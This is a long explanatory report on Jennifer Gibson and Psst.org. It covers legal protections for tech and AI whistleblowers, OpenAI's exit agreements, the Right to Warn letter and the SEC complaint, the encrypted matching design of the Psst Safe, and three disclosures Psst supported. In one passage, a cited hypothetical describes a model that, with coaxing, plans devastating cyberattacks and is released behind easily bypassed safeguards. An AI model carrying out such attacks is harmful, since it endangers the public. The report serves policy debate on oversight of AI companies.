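# Jennifer Gibson and Psst.org: legal and practical support for tech and AI whistleblowers

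## Jennifer Gibson's career and her response to OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Jennifer Gibson is an American human rights lawyer based in the United Kingdom who represents people inside technology companies and governments who want to report wrongdoing. In September 2024 she founded Psst.org with Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras, and in February 2026 she became its executive director. Psst is a non-partisan nonprofit that gives tech and AI workers free legal help. Since January 2025 it has also run an encrypted online deposit box that can connect insiders who have the same concern.

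### What makes a disclosure protected

A whistleblower is an insider who tells the employer, the authorities or the public about wrongdoing or danger. Some employers retaliate by dismissing, demoting or suing the person, or by harming them in some other way. A disclosure is protected when the law forbids that retaliation, which depends mostly on what the person reported and to whom.

American law mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes California's general whistleblower statute as the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, but it covers only violations of law. Under other laws, federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger, and railroad workers can report hazardous conditions, without naming a law that someone broke.

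Legal protection depends just as much on who receives the disclosure. A worker can go to the employer, a government body or the public, and going to the public is the least protected. Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect warnings about dangers only when workers make them to the company or the appropriate officials. Bullock and Arnold read the bill as excluding disclosures to the media and watchdog groups.

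A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a worker to reveal the employer's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it reveals nothing confidential. Neither prevents a worker from getting legal advice. *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials*, a guide from the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, says that talking to a lawyer about private company matters never breaches an NDA. An organisation of lawyers can therefore hear from people who could not safely talk to anyone else.

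### From drone strikes to tech companies

Gibson has a law degree from Stanford and a master's in international relations from Cambridge. Before she moved into technology, she spent ten years at Reprieve, a British human rights group, where her title was "Head of Extrajudicial Killings", Time reported in January 2025. She worked on American counterterrorism operations and represented relatives of civilians killed by US drones. She also investigated special operations raids and kill lists, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Who Watches the Warfighters?* (2026), the notice for a talk she gave at Harvard.

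In that work, Reprieve and similar groups sought accountability using information that national security whistleblowers had disclosed. Gibson told Time that many of those whistleblowers went to jail with very little media attention. She said that "we as civil society failed to really protect the whistleblowers who came forward."

In her next job, as legal director of The Signals Network, she tried to do better by building a programme to protect people who had spoken to journalists. She supported Mark MacGann, the source of the Uber Files, a leak of internal Uber documents. Psst's announcement of her appointment, *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director* (2026), credits MacGann's disclosures with setting off investigations and legislative inquiries. She also worked on legal and psychological support for Daniel Motaung, a former content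 moderator for a Meta contractor in Kenya.

Over these years she noticed that people who came forward in a group tended to fare better than those who acted alone. She says that a company cannot immediately tell which member of a group supplied the information, so it has no single person to go after, and that the members can still talk to each other once former colleagues stop calling. Wick (2025), in *Panel Highlights Growing Need for Whistleblower Protections Amid AI Boom*, reports similar testimony from Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee who spoke alongside Gibson at a webinar in October 2025. Alpine had sought advice from earlier whistleblowers. Those who had acted alone told her it had ruined their lives, while those who had acted with others called it the most important thing they had ever done.

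These are impressions from practice. Colleagues may join in only when the evidence is good and the risk looks bearable, in which case groups would do better even if numbers gave them no protection. The belief that numbers give protection still matters here because Gibson helped to build an organisation on it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced on the forum LessWrong that he had resigned. On 11 May he added that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, giving up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. This attracted far more attention than his resignation. The equity was vested, meaning he had already earned it. Press estimates of its value ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI,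 an organisation that supports AI insiders.

On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms risked losing vested equity. As Bullock and Arnold point out, the ban covered even criticism based entirely on public facts, so it went well beyond protecting secrets. The penalty had apparently been in OpenAI's departure papers since 2017, but outsiders learned of it late because the people who knew had promised not to mention it.

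By Piper's account, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested equity, and a memo to former staff repeated that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provisions that let OpenAI take equity back. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them.

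Kokotajlo kept his equity and was free to criticise OpenAI, though the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied. Bullock and Arnold stress that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had let it propose such exit terms, and that any competitor could still propose them. They see some chance that a court would refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower. But the prospect of being sued deters even someone who would eventually win.

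*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes OpenAI's retreat to media coverage and says the law offered little protection. Ganz and Koch are allies of Gibson who have written on legislation with her, but the dates support their explanation. Altman gave way one day after the article, before any court or regulator had acted.

Such pressure has affected AI companies unevenly. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in its severance agreements, began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. The January 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, gave Anthropic full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. According to AIWI's summary, OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10 on that question, and Meta and xAI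 scored zero.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name, and he has kept his job there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

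They argue that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. In their view, until effective oversight exists, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the employer that may be at fault.

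The signatories addressed their four requests to the companies and did not ask for legislation:

1. No agreement should forbid criticism over risks, and no company should punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support open criticism, including in public, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
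4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

On the last point, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

They also claimed that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because those protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Lawyers who have since examined the question largely agree. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* says existing protections generally cover only people who report violations of law. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose routine internal test finds that a new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under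 pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. After a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a crime in that, but an employee who had quietly taken the results to a government agency beforehand could not count on any remedy if the company fired them.

OpenAI replied politely and in general terms. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee that included board members. The hotline met only part of the signatories' request, which was for a channel that also reached regulators and an outside body. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits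 retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI's reviewers worry that the promise against retaliation may not be legally binding.

Some readers found the letter short on specifics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements prevented the signatories from saying more. This explanation is reasonable, since even Kokotajlo, who had refused the exit agreement, remained under a duty of confidentiality.

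This does not answer the whole complaint. Platformer also objected that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice, which people can describe without revealing secrets. More detailed accusations emerged within six weeks. Grassley's (2024) letter to Altman cites a Washington Post report of 12 July in which several employees said OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of the model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date.

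### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more OpenAI insiders filed a confidential complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair to press for an investigation. The letter became public on 13 July, when the Washington Post published a story based on a copy from Grassley's office.

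The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which dates from the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Companies can break it through wording alone. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC sanctioned the engineering contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct the language and contact the employees who had signed it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality terms it had imposed on clients. Given those precedents, OpenAI's promises in May would not have been a complete defence.

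Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained violations. They also had to waive the payments Congress created for whistleblowers whose information leads to successful enforcement. Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, make the company tell current and former staff of their right to report, fine it for each improper agreement, and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy.

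This was a much narrower case than the one the June signatories had made. Rule 21F-17(a) protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations, so it would not protect an engineer who wanted to warn a newspaper that a legal model was dangerous.

It is not known what the SEC did with the complaint. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, Kohn said the agency had responded, but the reporters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. On 1 August Grassley asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and whether it had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements. AIWI later wrote that no one had publicly disclosed any direct action on the complaint. The SEC could have dropped the matter, settled it informally or never taken it up.

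In July 2024, while still at The Signals Network, Gibson responded to the whistleblowers' SEC complaint about OpenAI in the organization's *OpenAI whistleblowers’ complaint to the SEC & our new Chief of Staff* (2024). She called the news that OpenAI was "using illegal NDAs" awful but not surprising, and said that "regulation is doomed to fail unless it protects those working inside these companies." She argued that insiders know best what is going wrong and how to fix it, so silencing them puts everyone at risk.

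Gibson used the word "illegal" for what was then only an allegation, and no public finding has confirmed it since. Kohn's press release used the same word, but his firm's fact sheet was more careful. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports that the fact sheet described the agreements as "potentially" violating several laws.

Her larger claim has better support, though she overstated it. Securities trading is heavily regulated and fairly well understood, yet the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Bullock and Arnold cite this figure to show how much regulators learn from insiders even where they have other sources. AI regulators had almost no other sources when the two wrote in 2025. But governments can also learn what is happening inside a company from outside audits, safety tests before release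 and compulsory incident reports. Without whistleblowers, regulation would be poorly informed but not necessarily "doomed".

### Gibson on NDAs in 2025

Gibson returned to the subject at the October 2025 webinar, asking, "If nothing is currently illegal in AI, how do you know you're covered?" *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), which she had written with four co-authors and published that June, proposed legislation to address this problem. According to Wick's report, she also said that upwards of 70% of tech workers have to sign NDAs, and that a way of protecting trade secrets had turned into "effectively gagging someone to protect the brand".

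The number is about right. *Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2021) uses a 2017 survey of visitors to a salary website, weighted to resemble the American workforce. In computer and mathematical jobs, 72.8% of respondents said they had definitely or probably agreed to an NDA, against 57% of all workers. The figures are slightly lower when workers are grouped by industry, at 65.1% in the information sector and 69.2% in professional, scientific and technical services. Other surveys find fewer NDAs overall. In research by Pennsylvania State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices, reported by HR Dive, about 45% of workers said they were subject to one.

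These figures count NDAs that protect source code the same as those that hide embarrassments, so they can't be used to assess the second half of her remark. A study by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, summarised in the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), provides better evidence. The economists examined millions of reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor to see what changed after California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using NDAs to conceal illegal conduct at work. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Average ratings fell by about 6%, with the drop concentrated among employers whose ratings were already low. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros". The broad agreements had been hiding bad news about employers, much as Gibson described, though this news concerned the treatment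 of staff rather than product safety.

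## How Psst's digital safe matches insiders who share a concern

Several people in a company may share a concern and never find out about each other, because whoever speaks first takes the greatest risk. Gibson calls this the first-mover problem. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that Mark MacGann, the source of the Uber Files, waited many months for colleagues to step forward before he acted.

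Gibson adds that each insider now has less to tell. In 2021 Frances Haugen leaked a large set of internal Facebook documents, and Gibson thinks tech companies responded by locking down information and watching their staff more closely. She told GIJN that she began to see people with "important information, but not enough to risk everything". In CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025) she gives the example of three insiders at Meta who each knew something about how the company was moderating posts during the war in Gaza. Two worked with different journalists and the third with a civil society group, and the story never came out. It may have failed for other reasons too, but one problem was that nobody had the whole picture, even though all three insiders had talked to someone.

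Gibson's remedy is to collect the pieces in one place without exposing the people who supply them. Lawyers and computer scientists call this an information escrow. A third party keeps a report sealed until a set condition is met, such as the arrival of a second report on the same matter. Psst opened its version, the Psst Safe, on 20 January 2025.

### Callisto

Gibson says the Safe is loosely modelled on Callisto, an American nonprofit that matches reports of sexual assault. Callisto first worked through universities, but since October 2023 anyone with an American university email address has been able to use its current system, Callisto Vault, according to the business school researchers Arrieta and Crivellini Eger. A survivor can write a private, time-stamped account and can also enter an identifier for the assailant, such as a phone number or social media account. If another survivor enters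 the same identifier, a lawyer contacts each of them separately. The survivors then decide whether to meet, report the assailant together or do nothing.

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) explains how an earlier version of the system kept an unmatched report locked even from those lawyers. The software turns the assailant's identifier into a secret straight line on a graph, and everyone who names the same assailant gets the same line. The key to the reports is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Each report contains only one point on the line, and the point's position depends on who the user is. Countless lines pass through any single point, so one report reveals nothing about the key, but two different points are enough to work out the line and therefore the key.

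As a simplified example, suppose one report contains the point (2, 13) and another contains (5, 22). The line through them rises by 3 for each step to the right, so it crosses the vertical axis at 7, which is the key. Someone who names the same assailant twice produces the same point twice, so they cannot trigger a match alone.

Callisto's staff never hold a key to the reports. Rajan and colleagues reason that if an employee could decrypt a report, a subpoena could force them to. Only outside lawyers can unlock reports, and attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, covers what they read.

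*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites Callisto's finding that survivors who visited its site at their university were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not. The visitors were probably already more inclined to report, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the matching helped.

Matching is also harder for Psst than it is with phone numbers, which can be compared exactly. Two engineers who know about different parts of the same problem may describe it in almost entirely different ways.

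### Making a deposit

The Safe is a web page where users write a detailed description of their concern. They can also tag it with the organisation's name, the department and the type of concern, and they can stay anonymous. According to Psst's *Whistleblower Support Directory*, the system encrypts both the deposit and any contact details.

Users also decide what should happen to the deposit. They can send it to Psst's lawyers at once, and Psst aims to respond within three business days, according to its *Safe* page. They can leave it sealed until someone else reports a similar concern. Or they can save a date-stamped record that nobody else reads, in case they want to act later. About a year after Psst's founding, GIJN reported that this private archive did not work yet, but Psst was offering it in August 2026. Gibson told GIJN that most early users wanted to speak to a lawyer right away.

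If a depositor chooses to wait, Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. When two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check and, if they do, contacts each depositor. Psst promises that no depositor will learn another's identity or see what the other has shared, and that everything stays confidential until the depositor decides otherwise.

Users consent in two stages. By making a deposit, they agree to matching, which includes letting a lawyer read the deposit to check a possible match. Anything further needs fresh agreement, and Time reports that both people must consent before Psst puts them in touch. Psst describes the process slightly differently on its home page, where it tells users that once their information finds a match they "can choose to have it de-encrypted" and sent to the legal team. The instructions inside the Safe are more detailed and probably closer to what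 Psst does, since tags alone can't confirm much. Someone who had read only the home page might be surprised that a lawyer had opened their deposit before asking them.

After a match, each depositor gets confidential legal advice on what to do next, if anything. They might go to a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist, or bring a lawsuit. If the story is meant for the press, Psst looks for a reporter who specialises in the subject. Amber Scorah, Gibson's co-founder, told CJR that by then the material has gone further than "just another tip in the wild". Depositors can remain anonymous throughout. According to AIWI, Psst does not accept document dumps through the Safe and is not the best fit for cases involving classified information.

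### Which version is in use

Psst launched essentially this system in January 2025. It built the system on Hush Line, the nonprofit Science & Design's open-source software for running encrypted tip lines. At launch, Psst could not reply to sources through the system, so any conversation had to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. Hush Line has since added chat, though Psst still encourages depositors to give a Signal or encrypted email contact.

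At the launch, Gibson also described a version that did not exist yet, in which a closed, secure language model would do the matching. She told Time that she wanted to take herself out of the process, so that not even she would read a deposit until it had a match. Unlike tags, such a model might also connect reports about two parts of the same problem that insiders had labelled differently, because it could compare the descriptions themselves. But it would need readable text, so Psst would have to decrypt every waiting report somewhere no person could see it.

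During 2025, Psst worked on a different kind of automatic matching with the Applied Social Media Lab, part of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The lab's prototypes compare tags without using a language model. In August, Jones (2025) reported in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Psst's staff were still matching deposits themselves while the algorithm was being developed.

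Almost two years after the launch, lawyers still appear to be looking for matches by hand. In June 2026 Psst advertised on its *About US* page for a software engineer to spend about three months on the next generation of the Safe, working from prototypes by the Harvard lab and the security specialist Micah Lee. On 4 December 2026 Psst still listed "encrypted pattern recognition across deposits" as a feature of upcoming versions.

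### The Harvard prototypes

The current Safe largely leaves it to its lawyers to check that an anonymous depositor works at the company in question. Some of the lab's tools address this problem by using evidence of employment that other parties already hold. Cryptography can confirm from that evidence where a depositor works without revealing their name.

Nora Trapp, a senior engineer at the lab, describes three sources of such evidence. Large organisations connect to the internet from known blocks of addresses, so a server can issue a signed token confirming that an anonymous visitor came from one of them. Sites such as LinkedIn check their members' work email addresses, and software can prove that LinkedIn did so while hiding the member's name and full address. Company mail servers add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, which can help show that a person controls an address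 there. In each case Psst would learn nothing about the depositor's identity except that they belong to Company Y, or in some cases used to.

The evidence is imperfect because small firms often have no recognisable block of addresses, and people who are not employees may use a company's network. Such a token also can't show by itself that two reports came from different people. Trapp answers that, in Psst's experience, outsiders rarely pose as insiders at the large organisations where the method works, and that lawyers or journalists would later filter out false reports.

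The Applied Social Media Lab built the Rendezvous Protocol to match reports. The depositor's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it. The device then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to separate servers, which different organisations would run. A server can see which company and type of issue a report concerns but can't read the report. Two reports match when they concern the same company and type of issue. Once enough matching reports have arrived, the servers release their fragments to the recipient.

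Two settings control this process. The threshold is the number of matching reports needed before the servers release anything, and the quorum is the number of servers whose fragments the recipient needs to rebuild a report. Suppose there are five servers, a quorum of three and a threshold of two:

1. An engineer at Company Y deposits a report tagged "AI safety". Each of the five servers receives one fragment and, having counted only one such report, keeps it.
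2. A hacker breaks into two of the servers. Two fragments are too few to rebuild anything. With a third, the hacker could rebuild the encrypted report but still couldn't read it without Psst's private key.
3. Some weeks later a colleague deposits a report with the same two tags. Each server now counts two reports and sends Psst its fragments of both.
4. One server is offline and another sends forged fragments. Psst can detect the forgery, and the other three servers supply enough to rebuild both reports, which Psst then decrypts with its key.

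Psst could not open either report if three of the five servers failed. If three servers secretly cooperated with Psst, it could read the engineer's report before the colleague came forward. Users therefore have to trust that most of the server operators will not collude with Psst's lawyers, instead of having to trust the lawyers themselves. Trapp says secret-sharing schemes inspired the protocol, and Callisto's line is an example of one. A scheme that needs three fragments can use a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola.

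Suitable operators may be hard to find. Arun and colleagues had proposed a similar division among independent parties, because a powerful target could coerce or compromise a single holder. Rajan and colleagues replied that such groups are hard to assemble and make it difficult to know whom to hold accountable when something goes wrong. They preferred one organisation with a clear duty to its users.

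The lab also explored trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas inside a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. A user's device can check which program is running there before it sends anything. Gibson's language model could read reports there, although users would have to trust the chip makers, some of whose products have had security flaws. Trapp suggests combining hardware from several makers with the Rendezvous Protocol. Psst asked for experience with this kind of hardware in its job advertisement, so the next Safe may well depend on it.

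### Why the number of users matters

Any matching system needs at least two people to report the same concern. Consider a hypothetical company where 20 people share a concern and each independently has a 5% chance of depositing it. The chance that nobody deposits it is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or about 38%. That leaves only about a 26% chance of two or more deposits.

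Someone who has already made a deposit has much better odds of a match, because only one of the other 19 needs to do the same. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. The first-mover problem partly remains, since most of the difficulty lies in getting anyone to deposit at all, but making a sealed deposit requires much less of people than making a public accusation.

Small changes in willingness to deposit have large effects. If each person's chance of depositing falls to 1%, the chance of at least two deposits drops to under 2%. If it rises to 10%, the chance of at least two deposits reaches 61%. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger make the same point about Callisto, whose value to each survivor depends on how many others trust it enough to use it. These figures also overstate the Safe's chance of finding a match, because they hold only if everyone tags the concern in a way that lets Psst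 recognise the match. Deposits that people save privately don't add to the pool.

Arun and colleagues argue that a person who accuses an employer with one or two others may be hardly better off than alone, and suggest a threshold of 50 reports could be more appropriate. Their design lets each user choose a number. In the invented example, though, raising the threshold from two to three cuts the chance of reaching it from 26% to about 8%, and a group of 20 people could never reach 50. For the small teams that know most about a frontier AI system, a low threshold is probably the only practical one, and the protection has to come from what the lawyers do after the match.

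### Security limits

The current Safe's most serious weakness is that Psst's lawyers can decrypt a deposit before there is any match. They promise not to, but the Safe lacks the cryptographic barrier that would prevent this in Callisto's design. Time points out that an adversary could sue Psst to try to obtain the key. Psst's defence is legal privilege, so it asks users who want to hear from a lawyer, now or after a match, to confirm that they are seeking legal advice. Privilege is a strong defence in an ordinary court case, but it offers little protection against a government or company that ignores the law. The Harvard protocol would help because anyone who seized Psst's key would also need fragments from several servers.

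The Safe also runs in a web browser, so users must trust the server that delivers the page and the browser that displays it. Time describes Signal as marginally safer for this reason. Micah Lee, an engineer who worked on Hush Line, accepted that the tool involves "some security and usability tradeoffs" in exchange for being easy to reach.

An employer could also file a false report about itself to find out whether anyone has complained. Arun and colleagues consider every escrow of this kind vulnerable to such probes. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own details into Callisto, so its lawyers check each report before doing anything else. Arun and colleagues propose deterring probes by tying every report to a real identity, which the system would reveal after a match. Psst can't do that while it promises anonymity, and proof of employment wouldn't keep out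 a manager who works at the company. Its main protection is that a lawyer stands between the two depositors. Even so, a manager who received a call about a match would learn that somebody had complained.

Gibson acknowledges the Safe's limitations but argues that the status quo is riskier. If the public keeps relying on the shrinking number of people willing to wreck their careers, she told Time, "there aren't going to be enough of them." Her argument is persuasive for an insider who would otherwise go to a journalist alone, because the Safe offers a lawyer first and perhaps a colleague. For someone who would otherwise have said nothing, a deposit adds a small chance of exposure, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Whether that risk is worth taking depends heavily on how many others are making deposits.

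## Three disclosures that Psst supported and what they show

The Safe played little part in the best-known disclosures that Psst has supported. Insiders at Microsoft had found one another before Psst existed, as had those at the wedding site The Knot, and Attaullah Baig, a security manager at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, on his own. These cases are mostly evidence of the other half of Psst's work, finding people lawyers and helping them deal with the press.

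### Microsoft's work for oil companies

Holly Alpine spent almost ten years at Microsoft, where she ran a programme of environmental projects near the company's data centres. She also co-founded a staff sustainability group that grew to nearly 10,000 members. Some members objected that Microsoft was selling cloud computing and AI to help oil producers extract more oil, while promising that by 2030 it would remove more carbon from the air than it emitted.

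In late 2021 a few members sent the company's leaders a memo with their objections. They calculated that a single deal with ExxonMobil could enable emissions equal to 640% of the carbon Microsoft aimed to remove that year, according to Drilled, which co-published an investigation by the news site Grist. Alpine (2024) wrote in *I loved my job at Microsoft, but I had to resign* that one such deal could exceed Microsoft's annual commitment by over 600%, which is slightly more than the memo's figure, since 640% of a target exceeds it by 540%. Either figure is the employees' own estimate of what the deal might enable, and ExxonMobil could presumably have bought some of the same help elsewhere. Alpine holds Microsoft responsible on the grounds that it sells more of this technology to the industry than all other vendors combined.

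Alpine and two colleagues took the memo to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who by her account agreed with most of it. Three months later, in March 2022, the company announced that it would build specialised extraction tools only for producers that had pledged to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. But the pledge did not have to cover emissions from burning the fuel, which can account for more than 85% of an oil company's total. Alpine says executives then promised staff further analysis that never arrived. She resigned in January 2024 with a colleague, who asked Grist for anonymity because they feared for their future in the industry.

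Alpine first spoke on the record that spring, to Grist. In September The Atlantic published a longer investigation by Karen Hao. The extract from it in Slashdot's *Microsoft Pushes AI For Climate Solutions While Marketing To Oil Giants* mentions hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former employees and executives. Many of the documents had also gone to the SEC with a whistleblower complaint. Selling software to oil companies is legal, so the complaint alleged that Microsoft had left the resulting climate harm out of its disclosures to investors.

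Time reports that Psst was helping a group of former Microsoft employees, while GIJN describes a single whistleblower. Time is almost certainly right, because Gibson used the case in her interview with the magazine to explain why whistleblowers are safer in groups. GIJN probably meant Alpine, the only person Psst names on its page about the case. That page, *Microsoft's Hypocrisy on AI*, credits Psst with helping her expose the contracts.

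Alpine gave her first interview months before Psst was founded in September 2024, so Psst cannot have persuaded her to speak. It didn't bring the group together either. The members met through an employee network that Microsoft supported, and they had been working on the problem for years. The group let people like Alpine's colleague contribute without becoming the public face of the complaint.

Microsoft had announced many of the oil deals itself and did not deny them. A spokesperson told Grist that the energy transition was complex and that technology had to serve today's energy needs while helping the industry decarbonise. Alpine now co-leads a campaign for policies and industry standards on the emissions that technology companies enable. Psst's page on the case mentions no result from the SEC complaint.

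### The Knot

Jennifer Davidson, Rachel LaFera and Cindy Elley used to work for The Knot, an American wedding website that sells advertising to shops, photographers and other suppliers. They went public together, under their own names, in July 2023. In *Behind its pretty facade, wedding site The Knot hides a dark side*, they accused the company of years of fraud and of retaliating against the women who flagged it. Davidson had come to believe in 2015 that advertisements she sold to large brands were not reliably appearing on the site. The jewellery trade magazine JCK reported that The Knot denied the accusations.

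Psst was founded 14 months later. It reposted the women's account and says it helped them as they told their story, which The New Yorker covered in 2025. The magazine spoke to more than 70 current and former employees and obtained records of over 200 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about The Knot and its sister site, according to PetaPixel's *The Knot Accused of Selling ‘Fake’ Leads to Wedding Photographers* (2025). Almost all the employees asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The Budget Savvy Bride, a wedding blog, reports that Senator Grassley has since asked the SEC and the FTC to investigate.

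### Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta

Baig joined WhatsApp in September 2021, after security jobs at companies including PayPal and Capital One. He says a security exercise soon showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers could copy or move users' personal data without leaving a trace. He believes this broke a privacy order that the FTC had imposed on the company in 2020, along with a $5 billion penalty. CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* also reports his claims that WhatsApp had no inventory of the user data it collected, that about 100,000 users a day were losing control of their accounts, and that ten engineers worked on security, when companies of similar size usually had around 200.

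By his account, he spent three years trying to get Meta to fix this from within. He raised his concerns five times in about a year, briefed executives in 2022, and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in January 2024. He says his supervisor first criticised his performance three days after he gave his first warning, and had praised his focus three months earlier. In November 2024 he reported Meta to the SEC and filed a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the branch of the Labor Department that handles such cases. In February 2025 Meta told him he would be part of a round of layoffs for poor performance, and his employment ended on 11 April.

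Baig sued Meta, Zuckerberg and four other executives on 8 September 2025, alone and under his own name. Psst was set up to make this kind of disclosure less necessary. Gibson led Psst's work for him. GIJN reports that Psst advised him on making the disclosure and found an employment lawyer to bring the case at no cost to him. Gibson told reporters that Meta could have fixed the problems but had chosen to "attack the messenger".

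WhatsApp called the suit "a familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor performance goes public with distorted claims. It also said Baig had never been head of security. His formal title was software engineering manager, and several directors ranked above him. Gibson responded by sending reporters emails in which Meta employees called him head of security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). Both sides may be right, since colleagues often describe a person by their work rather than their grade.

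OSHA's dismissal of Baig's complaint is better evidence for Meta. In a letter of 13 February 2025, the agency wrote that his allegations did not make even a preliminary case. It saw no likely link between his reports and his treatment, largely because the documents he had supplied showed that Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour. This is a serious finding from a neutral body, but it does not settle the matter. Baig alleges that the bad reviews were the retaliation, and that some cited his security complaints as a reason for marking him down. If so, the retaliation would itself have produced a long record of criticism.

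His lawsuit has struggled for a different reason. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules. On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the claim but left him free to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), Baig had not alleged enough to show that he had reported a breach of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, or conduct amounting to securities or wire fraud. Kim (2026) adds in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* that his reports did not concern internal accounting controls, which the act also covers.

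A judge deciding such a motion takes the plaintiff's facts as true and asks whether they would give him a legal claim. Baig could therefore lose even if he was right about WhatsApp's security. His warnings were largely about user data and the FTC's privacy order, and he had to recast them as warnings about what Meta told its investors. Gibson and her co-authors want to close a similar gap in the law for AI workers.

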